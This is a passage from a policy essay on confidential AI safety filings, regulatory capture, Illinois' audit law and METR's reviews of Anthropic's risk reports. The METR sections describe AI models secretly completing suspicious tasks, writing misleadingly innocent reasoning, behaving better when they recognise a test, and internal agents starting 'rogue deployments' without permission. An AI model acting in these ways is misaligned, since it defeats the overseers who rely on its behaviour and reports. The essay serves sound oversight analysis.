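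New York's office, DIGIT, is the newest. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, started as deputy director in September 2026. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, describes him as a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. Department of Financial Services staff with cybersecurity and AI experience were already helping. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the state planned to hire more people within months.

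The state has budgeted $10.4 million for the RAISE Act, including computer systems, but as of September had not announced the office's final size, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. DIGIT can also draw on the new research centre at Binghamton University, which The Paypers says has $55 million in donations and capital.

The two state offices need fewer staff to read filings than the AI Office does because companies send them shorter documents. But a short summary is harder to check, since an official needs to know the subject well to notice what a company has left out.

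An authority that understands the file may still fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them in time. Depositors could not read those findings until the bank had failed.

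### Regulatory capture

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation often ends up serving the industry it covers. Economists call this regulatory capture. It can happen without bribery when officials depend on a company for information, hope to work there later or gradually adopt its view of what is reasonable.

AI regulators are especially exposed to conflicts of interest because few people understand frontier models well, and AI companies employ many of those who do. When the AI Office hires someone from Google, it gains expertise it badly needs, but the new official may know the Google staff they deal with and could earn much more by going back.

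Outsiders can detect regulatory capture only by comparing what an authority knew with what it did. Confidential filing keeps them from seeing what it knew, and much of what it did happens in private dialogue. If the AI Office takes no action on a model, the public cannot tell whether the company's report was convincing, or officials misunderstood it or were afraid of upsetting the company.

Researchers with access to confidential files can sometimes test whether regulators are lenient. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used confidential ratings of American banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did.

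The study found no evidence that hopes of a job in banking explained the difference. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. Nobody could have measured the difference from public documents. The same method wouldn't work on the AI Office even with full access, because no second authority regularly judges the same model reports.

Leniency is easier to spot when a regulator publishes its conclusions. In July 2010 European regulators published stress test results for 91 banks, and only seven failed. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November the country needed an international bailout, largely because of its banks. Critics could point to the published passes, and regulators released far more data about each bank in the next round. If the AI Office privately accepted a weak safety case, critics would have no published conclusion to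 point to.

### The authority as a target for theft

Attackers can also steal confidential files from the authority that holds them. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and read companies' financial results before publication. In a 2019 complaint, the commission alleged that the hackers and the traders working with them made at least $4.1 million.

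In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency announced a cyberattack in which intruders accessed documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine, some of which later appeared online. The agency said the intruders had altered some of the leaked correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines, so a leak may mislead the public as well as expose secrets.

The AI Office would be an attractive target for thieves because it collects model reports from most of the leading developers. A thief could compare how each company protects its weights and attack the one with the weakest protection. California's files are less valuable because incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments don't have to contain as much technical detail.

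Theft can damage candour too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, disclosed in 2025 that intruders had read officials' emails, some of which contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then sent the regulator less information electronically.

Article 78 already requires the AI Office to protect its files and delete what it no longer needs. Officials could also read the most sensitive pages on a company's own systems, so there would be no second copy to steal. But the company could then see which pages the officials opened, and the office might lose access to the evidence when a dispute began.

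## Outside reviewers who see the full documents and report publicly

A company can also show its full documents to an outside reviewer, on its own systems if it prefers, and let the reviewer publish a judgement. The public then learns what someone who has read the secrets thinks, without seeing them. In the invented example about biological risk, a reviewer could tell Californians that the redacted number would be no use to an attacker, or that the company had left out an important forecast, without revealing the number or the forecast.

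Illinois will be the first state to require a yearly outside review. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law as SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The reviews published so far are voluntary, and the best documented are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Illinois' audit from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Illinois' framework requirement also begins in January 2028, so an auditor who starts that spring will have only a few months of conduct to examine.

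The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by using such specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings.

The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it published under the act. To protect secrets or security, the developer may require the auditor to read the documents on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and follow limits on notes and copies. These precautions make leaks less likely, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare a long framework with a year of test records.

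The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the rules
- who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the method and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

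The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, redactions, internal-use assessments and misleading statements. An auditor with both versions of a document should therefore check whether each redaction was necessary, which no official in California or New York routinely does. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every critical safety incident.

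METR calls this a procedural audit because the act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards for any model that scores 70 percent on a biology test. The auditor checks that the company ran the test, acted on the score and summarised the result. The company can pass even if models become dangerous at a score of 50 percent. A company with low standards and good records could get a better report than a cautious one that skipped a test it had promised.

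Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The developer writes the summary and chooses the redactions itself, but it must explain the redactions as it would those in a framework. It also sends the redacted copy to the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General.

The act gives these officials access to the report "with redactions, upon request", though METR's guide could give the impression that they may ask for the unredacted version. A request may therefore produce little more than the copy on the company's website. Yet the act also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from the state's Freedom of Information Act, so legislators seem to have expected them to obtain one. The Attorney General might get it through an investigation, but Illinois doesn't clearly provide the routine access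 that New York dropped from its law.

A developer that fails to have the audit done or to follow its own framework faces the same maximum penalties as under New York's law. A frank audit report could give the Attorney General most of the evidence for a case, so the developer has a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews go further than the Illinois audit will, because METR judges whether Anthropic's arguments are sound. One such argument is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging safety research.

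METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of the company's capability thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training hadn't taught the model to write misleadingly innocent reasoning.

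Anthropic initially replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader of the finished report could not have prompted this correction. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the list, but it could publish this account.

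METR had less success checking whether the answers were true. Anthropic let it interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but METR completed only one interview before publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

The most important redactions in that first report concerned how much more computing power Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR relied on this information but agreed that Anthropic should withhold it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared an estimate of the increase with METR, so readers could see that part of METR's agreement rested on evidence they couldn't check.

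METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, also assesses the reasons Anthropic gave for its five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property, but METR found that one of those passages contained only other commercially sensitive information. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

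Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed METR's view. One experiment tested how well the model could secretly complete a suspicious task during ordinary work. Anthropic said privately that the experiment had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less concerned about that ability but more suspicious of the other experiments.

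METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It found the evidence less convincing, partly because models may recognise a test and behave better during it. METR said its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't take over its researchers' work. METR saw the survey questions, and the most sceptical answer available on the crucial one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45 percent would therefore have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 1 percent.

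Anthropic had followed up with the five employees who initially gave more worrying answers. METR (2026), summarising the original version of this review, reports that Anthropic counted one missing answer as negative. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and prepared an updated review on that basis. It called the evidence in the report inadequate and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

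### Whether a reviewer can publish bad news

Anthropic could have vetoed both of the 2026 reviews. It allowed METR to publish the critical one without redactions, and in the Opus 4.6 review METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, which made the veto less useful because people would have asked why if a review had never appeared.

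Even so, a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may soften criticism in advance, and outsiders could not tell. METR wants future companies to be able to redact its reviews but not veto them.

METR tried something closer to this kind of review in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then one public report. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those deployments very hard to stop. METR did not need any company's approval for that conclusion.

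Each company could also withdraw silently before it had approved the use of its private information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

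METR says it made these choices partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions and, to its credit, is open about the terms. But readers can't tell from the report which company has the weakest controls.

An Illinois developer will have to publish the auditor's report, but it could still redact too much, and the confidentiality agreement might prevent the auditor from objecting in public. The act's whistleblower rules probably don't cover an outside auditor's staff. A simple remedy would be to let the auditor publish a note, as METR has done, on whether the redactions were justified.

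### Outside evaluators under the EU's Code

The Code's outside evaluators test the model itself, which Illinois' auditors don't have to do. The evaluators' reports go to officials and don't have to be published. According to METR's guide, a company that has signed the Code should engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months for its most capable ones. A new model that counts as similarly safe or safer is exempt.

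The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before a model's release. Where security allows, they may also get the model's reasoning, earlier test results and a version of the model with few safeguards. An evaluator with this access is much better able to find a dangerous capability than someone using the public product.

When the company attaches evaluators' reports to its model report, Measure 7.4 requires it to leave the evaluators in control of publishing their findings, so it can't use the filing as a reason to stop an evaluator from publishing. But the measure doesn't cancel an earlier contract in which the evaluator gave up the right to publish, and it doesn't require anyone to publish. Attaching a report also doesn't mean the company endorses it.

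The AI Office may therefore receive a harsh evaluation that the public never sees. In Illinois, the public will see at least part of every auditor's report, but the auditor won't have to say whether the model is dangerous. Neither law guarantees that the public will see an independent judgement of a model's safety.

### The promises of September 2026

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports on an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. The outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, they would assess whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models' alignment during training.

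OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

An evaluator embedded in a company can notice things that nobody put in a document. They might see a team skip a test, or learn of an escape, like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, before the company decides whether it qualifies as an incident. They could also examine a model during training, months before any transparency report. But the public gains little if evaluators can report only to the company, so the terms on publication matter as much as access.

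*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for legislation and describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Amodei argues that good practices spread when job candidates and customers reward them, because competitors then copy them. Altman's quick promise fits that account. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can happen but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". A practice that spreads this way can also disappear if candidates and customers lose interest.

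The Associated Press reported that on 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and gives the public no legal right to see what the auditors find.

### Who pays, who chooses and who is qualified

METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes one obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access, and a company unhappy with a review can decline the next one.

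An Illinois developer can't refuse an audit, but it can change auditors. The act bans payment that depends on the result, yet an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether an auditor could sell the same developer other services.

Anthropic has proposed a regulatory framework in which developers hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder. A system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient one. Assigning evaluators matters more than rating them, because a competent evaluator can still be lenient.

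As drafted in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and the state's AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would make it easier to find auditors and check their records, but a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor listed.

Assignment would also require enough reviewers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to build expertise. Even METR, one of the most experienced reviewers, didn't look deeply into whether automated AI research gives early warning of automation in other dangerous fields, saying it lacked the relevant expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

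The work is also slow. METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report took about nine weeks. At that pace, one team could complete five or six such reviews a year. AI companies and regulators also want to hire most of the people who could join such a team. The Illinois audit needs less scientific judgement, which makes it easier to staff because ordinary auditors can do more of the work, but also makes it less informative about danger.

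### If the authority published its own summary

A law could require the authority, instead of outside reviewers, to receive the full text, check the company's redactions and publish its own summary. Similarly, the European Medicines Agency removes commercially confidential information from its assessment report on each medicine it evaluates, then publishes the report.

The AI Office could do this most easily, since it already holds the unredacted frameworks and model reports. In the example about biological risk, it might publish this:

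> The company's account of its laboratory test is accurate. Its safeguards failed on a small share of harmful requests. We agree that it should withhold the method but not the failure rate. The company expects a later version to need stronger safeguards.

This paragraph would give readers most of what was missing from both public versions, and the company couldn't choose a more lenient author. The office could also use the same format for every company, which METR avoided in its four-company report. Article 78 would still require the office to protect trade secrets, but a summary this general shouldn't reveal any.

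However, the authority would need people who can write such summaries, and the AI Office's small staff already has a lot to read. Officials may also be reluctant to admit publicly that they accepted a weak report. If they misjudge a model, their summary could reassure people more than the company's own would, because readers expect a regulator to be impartial.

California and New York would first have to change their laws so that officials received the full documents. Illinois could make a smaller change by giving officials the full audit report and letting them publish a note on its redactions.

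An authority could also choose and pay the reviewers itself. The Commission can already hire outside experts to test models. If it used them more widely and published their conclusions, companies would no longer choose their own reviewers, and the AI Office wouldn't need to employ every specialist permanently.
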